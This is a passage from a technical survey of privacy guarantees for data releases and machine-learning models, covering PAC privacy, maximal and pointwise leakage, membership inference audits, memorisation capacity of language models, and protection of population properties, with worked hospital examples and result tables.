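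Zhang and Vorobeychik propose a variant, Residual-PAC privacy, which measures the uncertainty an attacker has after the release. They choose the noise by solving a game in which the owner looks for the smallest noise that meets the target and the attacker responds with the best inference it can make. They prove that the solution uses up the budget exactly and report a better balance of privacy and accuracy than either the original algorithm or differential privacy.

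### How much noise does it save?

Xiao and Devadas tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, each made up of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. They included each photograph in a sample with probability ½ and released the average of the sample. Noise with an average length of 0.28 was enough to keep the leak below 1 nat. Guaranteeing 1 nat for any photographs takes noise with a length of 17.7, 63 times as much. The typical error per number is 0.005 in the first case and 0.32 in the second. The algorithm that compares pairs of datasets gave a noise length of 3.94.

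The comparison sets a very demanding target for differential privacy, which has to protect each image at about ε = 0.03 to ensure that any 60,000 images together leak at most 1 nat. At the more common setting of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the same formula gives a noise length of about 0.5, less than twice what PAC privacy needed. Differential privacy at that setting limits the risk to every single image, whereas a limit of 1 nat in total could still let an attacker be certain about one of them.

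Xiao and Devadas also trained a small neural network, with 24,790 parameters, to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST. They trained it on 35,000 of the 70,000 images, drawn at random, and added noise to the finished parameters. With mutual information limited to 1 nat, the network's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.5%. There is no matching worst-case figure, because nobody has a general formula for how much one record can change the result of training a neural network. DP-SGD doesn't need such a formula because it clips each record's gradient, which limits the record's effect on each training step.

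PAC privacy does badly when the worst case is easy to calculate and close to the ordinary case. For the hospital's diabetes count, Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 14 and caps a membership attacker's success rate at 52.5%. PAC privacy with a budget of 1/128 nats adds noise with a standard deviation of about 280 and caps the success rate at 56%.

### Budgets over many queries

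Mutual-information budgets add up, much as epsilons do. In one of Xiao and Devadas's examples, the data owner draws 50 patients from a sample file of 100 hospital patients. Publishing their average age and weight with a budget of 0.5 nats requires noise of length 6.85, and publishing their average blood pressure with the same budget requires noise of length 2.60. Together the two releases leak at most 1 nat, and their combined noise length is 7.32. If the owner treats all the averages as one release with a budget of 1 nat, the noise length falls to 4.57.

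Simply adding the budgets for each answer becomes unsafe when an attacker can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. Suppose the secret is which of 128 possible samples the owner used, and earlier answers have narrowed it down to sample 5 or sample 6. The attacker now asks for a quantity that equals 1 for sample 5 and 0 for every other sample. This quantity hardly varies across the 128 samples, so the algorithm adds little noise. With a budget of 1/128 nats, the answer would convey about 0.2 nats to this attacker, roughly 25 times the budget.

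Earlier remedies either set the noise for the worst possible attacker, which gives up the advantage over differential privacy, or let the bound on the total leak grow with the square of the number of queries. In *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (January 2026), Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas keep the growth linear. After each answer, the owner calculates what a perfectly rational attacker would believe and uses those beliefs to set the noise for the next answer. In the example above, the owner would also have narrowed the secret down to samples 5 and 6, and would add noise with about 32 times the variance. Zhu and colleagues prove that the total leak is then at most the sum of the budgets, whatever questions the attacker asks.

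They used this to protect a model's answers rather than its parameters, an approach called private prediction. The owner prepares 128 random subsets of the training data, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and trains a model on each subset. The owner picks one subset at random and keeps the choice secret. When a user submits a photograph, all 128 models classify it. If they all label it "cat", the answer reveals nothing about which subset is secret, so it needs no noise. If they disagree, the owner adds noise to the answer from the model trained on the secret subset, in proportion to the disagreement.

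In these CIFAR-10 results, a membership attacker starts with a 50% success rate, and the last three columns give the highest rate that the theorem allows.

| Budget per query (nats) | Correct answers | Cap after 1 query | After 10,000 | After 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 95.8% | none | none | none |
| 2⁻⁸ (about 0.004) | 93.5% | 54.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 2⁻¹⁶ (about 0.000015) | 87.9% | 50.3% | 76.9% | 100% |
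| 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) | 87.8% | 50.0% | 51.7% | 67.1% |
| 2⁻³² (about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰) | 87.8% | 50.0% | 50.1% | 51.1% |

Accuracy stops falling at a budget of around 2⁻¹⁶, presumably because the noise has by then overwhelmed the disputed answers, while the unanimous ones stay exact at any budget. The method works better when the models agree more often. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories and only 500 training images in each, accuracy fell from 77.8% without noise to 56.1% at 2⁻³². In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, it fell from 85.1% to 69.1%.

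Zhu and colleagues also tried to infer membership from the answers, using the best possible reasoning about which subset was real. At 2⁻¹⁶, they guessed correctly 64.9% of the time with a million queries, while the theorem's upper bound there is 100%. At 2⁻³², they did no better than chance. They chose their queries at random from the training data, so better-chosen queries might have revealed more.

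The private answers can also be used to train a new model. Zhu and colleagues collected private labels for 210,000 public images and kept the 40% for which the noise was unlikely to have changed the label. A model trained on these was right 91.9% of the time, more often than the private answers were, and the success rate of membership inference was capped at 50.5%. Since the training used only answers that were already private, the owner can publish this model and allow unlimited queries.

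For comparison, Zhu and colleagues cite 72.3% as the best CIFAR-10 accuracy for a model trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 and no public data, and 94.7% for one first trained on public images. They describe a 51.1% cap on a membership attacker's success rate as matching ε = 0.04, but the two guarantees match only in that success rate. Differential privacy's limit also holds against an attacker who knows everyone else's record.

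### Databases and generated text

PAC privacy can also protect answers to database queries. An earlier system, PAC-DB, ran every query on 128 random samples of the people in the database, which made it far too slow for ordinary use. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (Battiston, Yuan and colleagues, March 2026) gets the same result from a single run. It turns each person's identifier into a string of 64 bits, half of them ones, and each bit records whether the person belongs to a different one of 64 samples. As the database reads a row, it updates 64 running totals at once. Queries typically take about twice as long as without protection.

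With a budget of 1/128 nats per released number, the median error was 3.2% on one standard set of business queries and 3.7% on another. Battiston and colleagues cap the success rate of membership inference at 53%, but the theorem gives about 56% for this budget, and 53% would need about 1/512 nats. The cap applies to a single released number. A query that returns ten numbers uses ten times the budget, which raises the cap to about 70%.

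The system draws new samples for every query, so its budget covers only one query, not a whole session. Someone could repeat the hospital's diabetes query 10,000 times and average the answers, which would reduce the standard deviation from about 280 to about 2.8.

When a language model generates text, each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a query and becomes part of the next one. In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (September 2026), Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani applied Zhu and colleagues' method to GPT-2-small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. They drew 128 overlapping samples from about 2,000 Wikipedia articles and fine-tuned a version of the model on each. The versions vote on every token, all using the same random numbers so that two versions with similar predictions do not pick different tokens just by chance.

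At 2⁻³² nats per token, the system kept 74% of fine-tuning's improvement over the public model, with membership inference success capped at 51.1% after a million tokens. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani compared it with PMixED, a method for differentially private text generation, at equal caps on membership inference. Their system kept 98% of the gain it achieves without noise, at every length from 100 to a million tokens. PMixED kept at most 56%, and between 1% and 3% at a million tokens.

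With only 128 possible secrets, the uncertainty left about the secret after each session could also be calculated. The actual leak was about 17% of the budget. The accounting counts the same leakage for every token, including the many tokens on which all the versions agree and which therefore leak nothing.

### What exactly is the secret?

Xiao and Devadas acknowledge that PAC privacy does not apply when the data owner can neither simulate nor sample from the data's source. A hospital, for example, does not know the true distribution of its patients' records. In practice, it can create a distribution by drawing a random subset of the records it has, as all the systems described above do. The guarantee then covers which records the hospital drew and treats the full pool as public knowledge.

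This makes a large difference for the 10,000 people who drank from the same well, where a parasite infected either all of them or none. If the clinic could specify a distribution with both outcomes at equal odds, the count of infections would have a standard deviation of 5,000. A budget of 1/128 nats would then require noise with a standard deviation of 40,000, which would largely hide whether the village was infected. But if the clinic creates the randomness by sampling from its real records, and everyone is infected, the count in a random half is always about 5,000. The noise then needs a standard deviation of only 400, so the released count reveals that the whole village is infected.

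A single person's diagnosis can leak in the same way. Suppose the hospital answers counts from random samples of its records and adds no noise when all the samples agree. Somebody asks how many patients with Mr A's name and date of birth have diabetes. If he doesn't have it, every sample gives a count of 0, and the hospital publishes exactly 0. If he does, the count is 1 in about half the samples, so the hospital adds noise and publishes something like 3.7. The noise reveals his diagnosis. The hospital still stays within its privacy budget, because the answer reveals almost nothing about whether it drew Mr A's record.

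Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani observed something similar in generated text. They planted secret strings in the training articles and made the models memorise them. At one budget, an attacker could not tell better than chance whether the real sample contained a given string. The system still printed the string, about equally often whether or not the real sample contained it, because half of the 128 versions had memorised it in either case. A hospital could therefore truthfully say that nobody can tell whether it used a patient's notes, even though its system quotes from them.

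Using only 128 samples also makes one kind of attack easier. Each patient is in half of the samples, so an attacker who has the list of samples and learns from another source whether ten particular patients were in the real one can usually identify it and then see who else was in it. Zhu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the attacker learns about the secret only from the answers. Most real attackers would not have the list, but the guarantee of differential privacy holds even if they do.

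Population properties fall outside the guarantee as well. For a property θ, such as the share of patients with diabetes, the information in a release splits into two parts:

I(X;Y) = I(θ;Y) + I(X;Y | θ).

The noisy diabetes count at ε = 0.1 conveyed about 1.7 nats to an outsider who was unsure whether the share was 12% or 15%. About 0.7 nats concerned the share, and the other 1.0 concerned the particular patients. PAC privacy assumes the attacker already knows the distribution, so it would count only the 1.0 nats about the patients. Xiao and Devadas point out that a mechanism whose output depends only on the distribution achieves perfect secrecy for the whole dataset. A model that had learned only the population would therefore count as leaking nothing, and so would the exact rate of diabetes in the district.

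They argue that if a task is hard for an attacker who knows the distribution, it must be even harder for one who doesn't. This is true of guessing which records the owner drew. But an attacker who doesn't know the distribution can learn it from the release, and the insurer needed only the distribution to double Ms K's premium.

Most of the reduction in noise comes from this assumption. If a pattern looks the same in every sample, the algorithm adds no noise to it, whether the pattern is what a cat looks like or the share of obese patients over 70 who have diabetes. Zhu and colleagues call this a "win-win" for learning and privacy because models that generalise well need less noise, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to hide the pattern.

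An owner could make the guarantee cover the share by choosing a distribution in which the share is uncertain, such as one where it is equally likely to be 12% or 15%. The hospital's count of diabetics would then have a standard deviation of about 154, and a budget of 1/128 nats would require noise of about 1,230, which is more than the hospital's 1,200 diabetics.

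## What do averages over a population show, and what do they hide?

An average shows how much a mechanism leaks across many runs, but it can hide a rare run that leaks everything. Suppose a patient's record consists of 20 random bits. A faulty program prints the whole record once in 1,000 runs and otherwise prints nothing. Its output conveys 20/1,000, or 0.02 bits, of mutual information about the record. A second program prints the first bit in every run but flips it 41.7% of the time, which also conveys 0.02 bits. Someone who sees the second program's output can guess that bit correctly 58% of the time and learns nothing about the other 19. But if 1,000 hospitals each run the first program once, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them prints a patient's full record.

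The theorem behind PAC privacy uses only the mutual information of the two programs, so it gives both the same cap of about 0.2% on the chance of recovering the whole record. The cap is correct for both, but it applies to the average over runs and does not help the patient whose record was revealed.

Pure differential privacy distinguishes the two programs. The first prints a particular record with probability 0.001 if the patient has that record and 0 otherwise, a difference that no finite ε allows. The second satisfies the definition at ε = 0.34. But the first program satisfies the looser form, with δ = 0.001, even at ε = 0, so by that standard the faulty first program looks safer than the second.

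### Measuring how much a release helps a guess

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, looked for a measure that would rank such cases sensibly. They had in mind systems that leak secrets by accident. For example, a remote login over SSH sends each keystroke as the user types it. An eavesdropper cannot read the encrypted keystrokes but can time them, and earlier researchers had used the timing to cut the number of passwords worth trying by a factor of at least 250.

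Their measure, maximal leakage, starts from an attacker who wants to guess some secret U that depends on the data X. The designer does not know which secret. For each possible U, one divides the attacker's chance of guessing it after seeing the release by the chance of guessing it beforehand. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest such ratio. Searching through every conceivable secret sounds hopeless, but Issa and colleagues prove that the answer is simply

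L(X→Y) = log Σ_y max_x P(y | x).

Maximal leakage is computed by finding each output's highest probability under any possible data, adding these probabilities, and taking the base-2 logarithm of the sum. The faulty program prints nothing with probability 0.999 for any record, and prints each of the 1,048,576 possible records with probability at most 0.001. The sum is about 1,050, so the maximal leakage is about 10 bits. An attacker's chance of guessing the record rises by the same factor of 1,050, from about one in a million to about one in a thousand. The program that flips one bit has a maximal leakage of 0.22 bits.

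A similar example by Geoffrey Smith had convinced Issa and colleagues that mutual information was the wrong measure. The secret is a random 64-bit number. One system reveals the whole number if it is divisible by eight and otherwise reveals almost nothing. Another always reveals the first nine bits. By mutual information, the second system leaks more, at 9 bits against 8.2. But an attacker learns the whole secret from the first system one time in eight, and always has 55 bits left to guess with the second. Maximal leakage is 61 bits for the first system and 9 for the second.

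Maximal leakage is always at least as large as mutual information, and there is no limit to how many times larger it can be. Calculating it also requires less knowledge of the data, because it depends on which data values are possible but not on how likely they are. It stays the same if the attacker can make several guesses or chooses which secret to guess after seeing the output.

Differential privacy sets an upper limit on maximal leakage. In local differential privacy, where each person's answer gets its own noise before anyone collects it, the maximal leakage is at most ε. For example, randomised response with two coin flips has an ε of 1.1, a maximal leakage of 0.41 nats and a mutual information of at most 0.13 nats.

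For the hospital's noisy diabetes count at ε = 0.1, the formula gives a leakage of about 6.2 nats (9 bits) for the whole dataset, if any count from 0 to 10,000 is possible. The count therefore makes any guess about the patients at most about 490 times likelier to succeed. Guessing the exact number of diabetics reaches this limit, with the chance of success rising from 1 in 10,001 to about 5%. But the limit does not protect a secret that was already easy to guess. Someone guessing whether 12% or 15% of the patients have diabetes starts with a 50% chance of being right, so doubling that chance would make them certain.

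### Scoring each output separately

Maximal leakage still averages over outputs, and Issa and colleagues say that it suits a designer who can accept a disclosure if it is rare enough. Pointwise maximal leakage, mentioned earlier, instead scores each output by the logarithm of the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any value of the secret:

ℓ(X→y) = log max_x P(x | y) / P(x).

The faulty program scores 0 bits when it prints nothing and 20 bits when it prints a record. Averaging the factors and then taking the logarithm gives maximal leakage again.

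| | Prints the record once in 1,000 runs | Prints one bit, often flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.02 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Maximal leakage | 10 bits | 0.22 bits |
| Pointwise maximal leakage, worst output | 20 bits | 0.22 bits |
| Pure differential privacy | no finite ε | ε = 0.34 |
| Differential privacy with δ = 0.001 | ε = 0 | ε = 0.33 |

ε-PML requires every output to have a pointwise maximal leakage of at most ε. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* argues that this draws the line between private and public facts in the right place. The paper treats facts that hold for nearly everyone in the population as the useful content of a release, and facts peculiar to one dataset as the private content. The guarantee therefore lets through much of what the insurer used against Ms K by design. If ε is 1 nat, an output can multiply any probability by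 at most e, about 2.7. An attacker with a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a 20-bit record can then reach only about three in a million. But the same limit lets an attacker become certain of anything that was already more than 37% likely, so it offers little protection for a common answer to a yes-or-no question. Someone who starts out 88% sure that a patient does not have diabetes may end up certain.

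*Privacy protection under the exposure of systems' prior information* (Liu, Kawano and Cao, 2025) applies the measure to a building that sends room temperatures to a control centre. An eavesdropper can tell from the readings when somebody opens a window or goes to bed, so each room adds Gaussian noise. The eavesdropper is assumed to know how the temperature usually behaves. For a single room, the leakage is I + z²/2 nats, where I is the mutual information and z is how many standard deviations the noisy reading lies from its usual value. If the noise varies as much as the temperature does, I is 0.35 nats. A reading near its usual value leaks about that much, while a reading three standard deviations away leaks 4.85 nats, which is a factor of nearly 130 (e^4.85). Mutual information averages over all readings, so it is the same for a resident with regular habits and one who had an unusual night.

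No finite ε holds for every reading in this system, because a Gaussian reading can be any distance from the average. Liu, Kawano and Cao therefore allow the limit to fail with probability δ. This is often unavoidable, but it allows the faulty program again, since that program satisfies their definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001.

A designer can also set a different leakage limit for each output. Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Privacy-Utility Trade-offs Under Multi-Level Point-Wise Leakage Constraints*, give the example of a clinic that reports patients as "healthy", "low risk", "high risk" or "critical", and lets the first two reveal more than the others. They look for the design that conveys the most information on average within the limits. When the limits are small, and the private and useful data are related in a certain way, the best design uses only the two outputs with the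 loosest limits. In the example, the clinic would never report anybody as "critical". This design is optimal when usefulness is measured by mutual information, which gives no extra weight to the patients the report is meant to find.

### Membership tests on trained models

All these formulas require the probability of each output for each possible dataset. Nobody can write down those probabilities for a large neural network, so researchers attack models instead and count how often the attacks succeed. The usual attack is membership inference.

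*Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (Izzo, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) defines privacy through a membership inference test. The data owner trains on a random half of the records, and an attacker who sees the result guesses whether a given record was in that half. The training procedure has membership inference privacy at level η (eta) if no attacker is right with probability above ½ + η. Every ε-differentially private procedure meets this definition with ½ + η = 1/(1 + e^(−ε)), which caps the attacker's probability of being right at 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and 73% for ε = 1.

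The reverse is false, and their proof uses a program similar to the faulty one. Suppose the hospital draws 5,000 of its 10,000 patients and publishes each drawn patient's file with probability 0.001. An attacker who wants to know whether Mr A was drawn will usually see nothing about him and can only guess "no". The attacker is right 50.05% of the time, which is the most that differential privacy allows at ε = 0.002. Yet the hospital publishes five complete files per run on average. Izzo and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest checking the output before releasing it.

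The score also depends on the comparison group. In another of their examples, researchers train a model to predict blood pressure using only patients with a certain chronic disease, in whom blood pressure follows a different pattern. If Mr B's blood pressure fits the model, he probably has the disease and could have been in the data. Any useful model would reveal this, so Izzo and colleagues compare members only with non-members from the same private dataset. The score then measures whether the model distinguishes one patient with the disease from another, not whether it reveals that Mr B has the disease.

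Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023), in *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, derive the average accuracy of the best possible attack. They compare the trained model paired with one of its training records to the same model paired with a fresh record from the same population. Let Δ be the largest difference in the probability of any event between the two pairs. If members and non-members are equally common, the best attack is right with probability ½ + Δ/2. The difference Δ is at most √(I/2), where I is the mutual information between the model and one training record. If I is 0.02 nats, the best attack is right at most 55% of the time.

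Δ provably approaches its maximum of 1 in regression models trained until their error on the training data is almost zero. The attacker checks whether the model predicts a person's value almost exactly. In a simulation of a neural network, the error was below one millionth for every training record and for almost no others. For models that depend on the data only through averages, Δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of records n grows.

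This shrinkage holds for the average record and an attacker who knows only the population distribution. An exact count of 1,200 diabetics among 10,000 patients has a Δ of 0.0026 by their formula, so the best membership attack is right 50.13% of the time. The count is practically harmless on that measure, but someone who knows the other 9,999 diagnoses can subtract to learn the last one.

### Few false alarms, and planted records

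An average can also make two very different attacks look the same. Suppose 5,000 of the hospital's patients are in the training data and 5,000 are not. One attack has a 50.5% chance of being right about each patient. Another identifies 50 of the members with certainty and labels everyone else a non-member. This attack is also right about 50.5% of the patients, but it exposes 50 people.

For this reason, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers should report an attack's true-positive rate (the share of members it finds) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of outsiders it wrongly labels as members). The first attack finds about 0.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no better than random guessing. The second finds 1% with no false positives.

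The same two rates connect an attack to differential privacy. If training satisfies the definition for ε and δ, then every attack obeys

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

Suppose an attack finds 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The ratio of these two rates is 100, so ε must be at least ln 100, or about 4.6, if δ is negligible. The attack's average accuracy is 55%, which alone shows only that ε is at least 0.2.

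Auditors also plant their own records, often called canaries, such as an invented patient's note containing a random number. A guarantee for every record must hold for the most unusual one, and a typical note tests it poorly because the model can predict most of it from other notes. The auditor also knows which canaries went into the training data. Auditors can then compute a planted secret's exposure, a score that Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2019. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) explains that exposure compares the likelihood a model gives to the secret with the likelihood it gives to alternatives. A 20-bit secret has an exposure of 20 bits if it ranks first among the roughly one million possible values, and 10 bits if it ranks 1,024th.

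Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, planted secrets to compare two ways of fine-tuning a language model. They trained only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that people often share separately from the model. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the correct answers word for word, including the secrets. With this method, the adapter stored 92% of the bits in two-digit secrets and 60% of those in eight-digit ones. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good answers among those it has generated. With GRPO, the adapter stored none of the bits, because the model rarely or never produced a secret by chance and so never earned a reward for one.

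A figure like 60% is an average. If the secrets are eight-digit patient numbers, it could mean that the adapter stores six in ten of them completely and nothing about the others, or that it narrows each one from 100 million possibilities to about 1,600.

### How many bits does a model memorise?

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure memorisation directly in bits. Earlier work often used extraction, giving a model the beginning of a training text and checking whether it produced the rest. Morris and colleagues object that a model can complete the text without having memorised anything. A model that can do arithmetic will answer "What is 2^100?" correctly whether or not the question was in its training data.

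They therefore split what a model knows into two parts. Generalisation is information about the process that produces the data, and unintended memorisation is information about the particular dataset beyond that. With Θ for the true process, X for the dataset and Θ̂ for the trained model, unintended memorisation is

H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂).

This is the mutual information between the data and the model for someone who already knows the population. It measures the same part of the leakage as PAC privacy, and it leaves out population properties for the same reason.

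The formula is defined over many possible datasets and models, but a researcher has only one of each, so Morris and colleagues replace entropy with the length of a compressed file. A language model assigns each text a probability p, and arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can use the model to store the text in about −log₂ p bits. Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the population. If a patient's note takes 90 bits with the reference model and 60 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 30 bits of it. If the trained model does no better than the reference model, the figure is zero.

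Researchers measured how much a model can memorise by training small models on random sequences, which leave nothing to generalise. Each sequence had 64 tokens chosen from 2,048, or 704 bits. The total memorised grew with the dataset up to a limit proportional to the number of parameters. This limit averaged 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit precision, so most of the extra storage went unused. A model with 6.9 million parameters could memorise about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 sequences.

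On real text, the models memorised until they reached capacity. With more data beyond that point, they began to generalise, and unintended memorisation fell. When the dataset was large enough, extraction succeeded about as often on unseen texts as on training texts, so generalisation explained all the successes.

Morris and colleagues also predicted from capacity and dataset size how well a simple membership attack would work, and tested the predictions on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The predictions were usually within a couple of hundredths of the measured score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They concluded that most modern language models have too much training data for the attack to work on the average text. For example, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. If it were trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would be one bit for about every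 500 tokens, roughly the length of a medical note.

Models memorise some texts more than others. Morris and colleagues found that texts with rare words were memorised the most. Seventeen of the twenty most memorised texts contained languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, which were rare in the mostly English data. One Japanese sequence had the third-highest memorisation score, and the model reproduced all of it from a single token. The average text was safe in this experiment, but a patient's notes may not be if they are unlike everyone else's.

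The result also depends on the reference model. For real text, Morris and colleagues used a larger model trained on a much bigger collection that included the smaller model's data. If the reference model has memorised a note, the measure will count part of what the smaller model memorised as generalisation. With a reference model trained on none of the hospital's notes, it would count common medical phrases as memorised.

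Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier estimated capacity at about 2 bits per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4. Later studies have produced different figures. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied the method of Morris and colleagues to small models that had to memorise one random label for each four-token input, and Tan and colleagues applied it to fine-tuning.

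| Study | What the model memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented biographies | about 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | random sequences, training from scratch | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Song and Ye | random labels | about 0.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | random sequences, fine-tuning the whole model | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | random sequences, adapters on a small model | 2.0 to 3.4 |

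Training time accounts for some of the variation. Tan and colleagues' figures were 14% to 34% lower when they stopped training after a sixteenth of the steps. The location of the parameters also matters. Adapters on the layers that process each position separately stored 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size on the attention layers.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that studies which found capacity growing in proportion to parameters, including that of Morris and colleagues, trained their models too briefly and tuned their settings too little. They trained for up to 40,000 passes over the data and searched for the narrowest one-layer model that could recall every fact in a set of random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France". From 45 facts to nearly 50,000, the necessary width grew only with the logarithm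 of the number of facts. They suggest that language models may have substantially more capacity than earlier experiments indicated.

Their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every person, place or thing mentioned and which grew with the number of facts in their experiments. So the result does not show that a fixed number of parameters can hold an exponentially growing number of bits, which is impossible at 16 or 32 bits per parameter. It does show that a ceiling found in one experiment may be too low, and Morris and colleagues had described theirs as a lower bound.

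The dispute over capacity per parameter matters little for a hospital. Ten thousand records of 20 bits each total 200,000 bits. A model would need about 56,000 parameters to hold them at 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 250,000 at 0.8, and both sizes are tiny by current standards. Limited capacity protects the average record only when the training data far exceed what the model can hold, as with a large model trained on the web. It does not protect the records of a hospital that fine-tunes such a model on its own notes.

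### What an audit can and cannot establish

An estimate of the mutual information between a model and its training data would cover every attack at once, but an auditor can't get one from a single model. That model is one draw from the distribution of models that the training procedure could have produced. Retraining many times takes a lot of compute and can still miss a rare leak. If auditors each ran the faulty program 100 times, 90% of them would see no leak and would estimate its size at zero.

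David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved a general limit of this kind: without assumptions about the distribution, no method can certify more than roughly ln N nats of mutual information from N samples. Retraining a model a thousand times could therefore certify at most about 7 nats, while a model with 100,000 parameters can store some 350,000 bits. Maximal leakage is also hard to estimate. By the formula of Issa and colleagues, estimating it for the faulty program from its output alone would take on the order of tens of billions of runs. PAC privacy avoids this problem by adding noise, which makes an upper bound easy to calculate.

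Attacks give lower bounds on privacy leakage, which can be enough to disprove a privacy claim. Suppose a vendor claims to have trained a model with ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack should find more than about 0.27% of members. If one finds 10%, and the auditor has tested enough records to rule out luck, the claim is false. False claims occur in practice because differential privacy is easy to implement wrongly. Izzo and colleagues note that even a computer's rounding errors can invalidate a guarantee.

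The number of tests limits what an auditor can show. An attack that wrongly flags none of 1,000 non-members could still have a false-positive rate as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Even if the attack found every member, the auditor could not conclude that ε is above about 5.8. An auditor can run many tests with little compute by planting many canaries in one training run, but the analysis has to account for possible interactions between them.

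A failed attack establishes much less. Aubinais and colleagues point out that another attack may still succeed. In the gradient experiment, for example, an attack that had seemed to fail worked after one small change. A failure to extract training data is also inconclusive. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) stresses that training data are either in the model or not, whether or not anyone extracts them. It also warns that the often-repeated estimate that language models memorise 0.1% to 10% of their training sequences is an average from particular extraction procedures on particular models.

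An audit also does not rate a single model in the way people often expect. Aubinais and colleagues show that the best possible attack on a fixed model and dataset always succeeds perfectly, because one possible attack is a list of the right answers. Only a training procedure can have a meaningful score, averaged over the datasets and random choices that might have occurred. A hospital that publishes one model therefore learns from an audit how its procedure usually behaves, not how much that model reveals about its patients.

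Membership audits also test only whether a record was in the training data. To detect other leaks, such as the share of women in the census classifiers' training data, an auditor has to use the property inference game.

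## Can a population property itself be kept secret?

A hospital can keep its share of diabetic patients secret, but it must specify that share as the secret and accept that anything it releases will be vague or wrong about it. The simplest method is to publish nothing. Chen and Ohrimenko's *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* gives the example of Lebanon, where the 1932 census revealed the balance between religions. The country has not held a national census since, because the subject is so sensitive. Less drastic methods add noise, round figures or alter the data.

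### One bit about a disease share

In the earlier district example, the share of diabetics, θ, is either 10% or 12%, and an outsider thinks the two equally likely. The outsider therefore has 1 bit of uncertainty about θ, so the information that the release Y carries about it, I(θ;Y), is at most 1 bit. The table shows I(θ;Y) and the outsider's success rate at guessing θ when the release is the hospital's count of diabetics with three sizes of Laplace noise.

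| Noise scale | Standard deviation of the noise, as a share of patients | Outsider right | I(θ;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (ε = 0.1 for each patient) | 0.14 points | 99.8% | 0.99 bits |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 70% | 0.12 bits |
| 2,000 | 28 points | 52% | 0.002 bits |

Noise that hides each patient well still reveals almost the whole bit, and hiding the share takes so much noise that the count becomes useless. If the hospital wants to publish something other than the count, it can more easily hide the share and keep the release useful.

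### The privacy funnel

The privacy funnel looks for the release that leaks least about the secret while staying useful. Hsu and colleagues write it as

minimise I(S;Y) subject to I(X;Y) ≥ R,

where S is the secret, X the data, Y the release, and R the amount of information about the data that the owner insists on keeping. The minimum is over every possible way of producing Y from X.

For example, let S be the share θ, and let X consist of the share and whether readmissions peak in winter or summer. Suppose the two seasons are equally likely and independent of the share. X then holds 2 bits. If the hospital wants its release to carry 1 bit about X, it can publish only the season and leak nothing about the share. If it wants 1.5 bits, the season supplies only 1, so the release must reveal at least half a bit about the share. The hospital can reach that minimum by publishing the season with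 a statement about the share that is wrong 11% of the time. To release all 2 bits, it must publish both facts exactly.

The privacy funnel assumes that the data owner knows how the secret and the data are related. Hsu and colleagues describe neural networks that instead learn an approximate solution from examples. One network altered photographs of faces to hide each person's sex. A second network could still place the right person among its top five guesses, out of 200 people, more than 90% of the time. The secret in this experiment was an attribute of each person, not a population property such as the proportion of women.

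In *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) object to the privacy funnel's use of mutual information to measure both usefulness and privacy. Any one-to-one scrambling of the data gets the highest usefulness score, even if no reader could make sense of it. Mutual information can also rank releases in the wrong order of privacy, as in Geoffrey Smith's example of the two systems that leak a 64-bit number.

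### Attribute privacy

Differential privacy protects the rows of a data table, one for each person. *Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) defines two kinds of protection for a fact about a column, such as the number of patients recorded as having diabetes. Both build on Pufferfish, a framework in which the data owner lists the secrets and the plausible data distributions.

- Dataset attribute privacy hides a fact about the records the owner holds. Everyone may know how common diabetes is in the country, but a hospital may still want to hide the share among its own patients.
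- Distributional attribute privacy hides a fact about the population the records came from. A company might want to hide whom it markets to, because the demographics would reveal its strategy.

In both cases, the probability of any release under one value of the secret is at most e^ε times its probability under another, plus δ. This bound holds for an attacker who sees the release and has any of the listed beliefs about how the data arose.

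For dataset attribute privacy, the mechanism adds Gaussian noise with variance

(c·Δ/ε)² − V, where c = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

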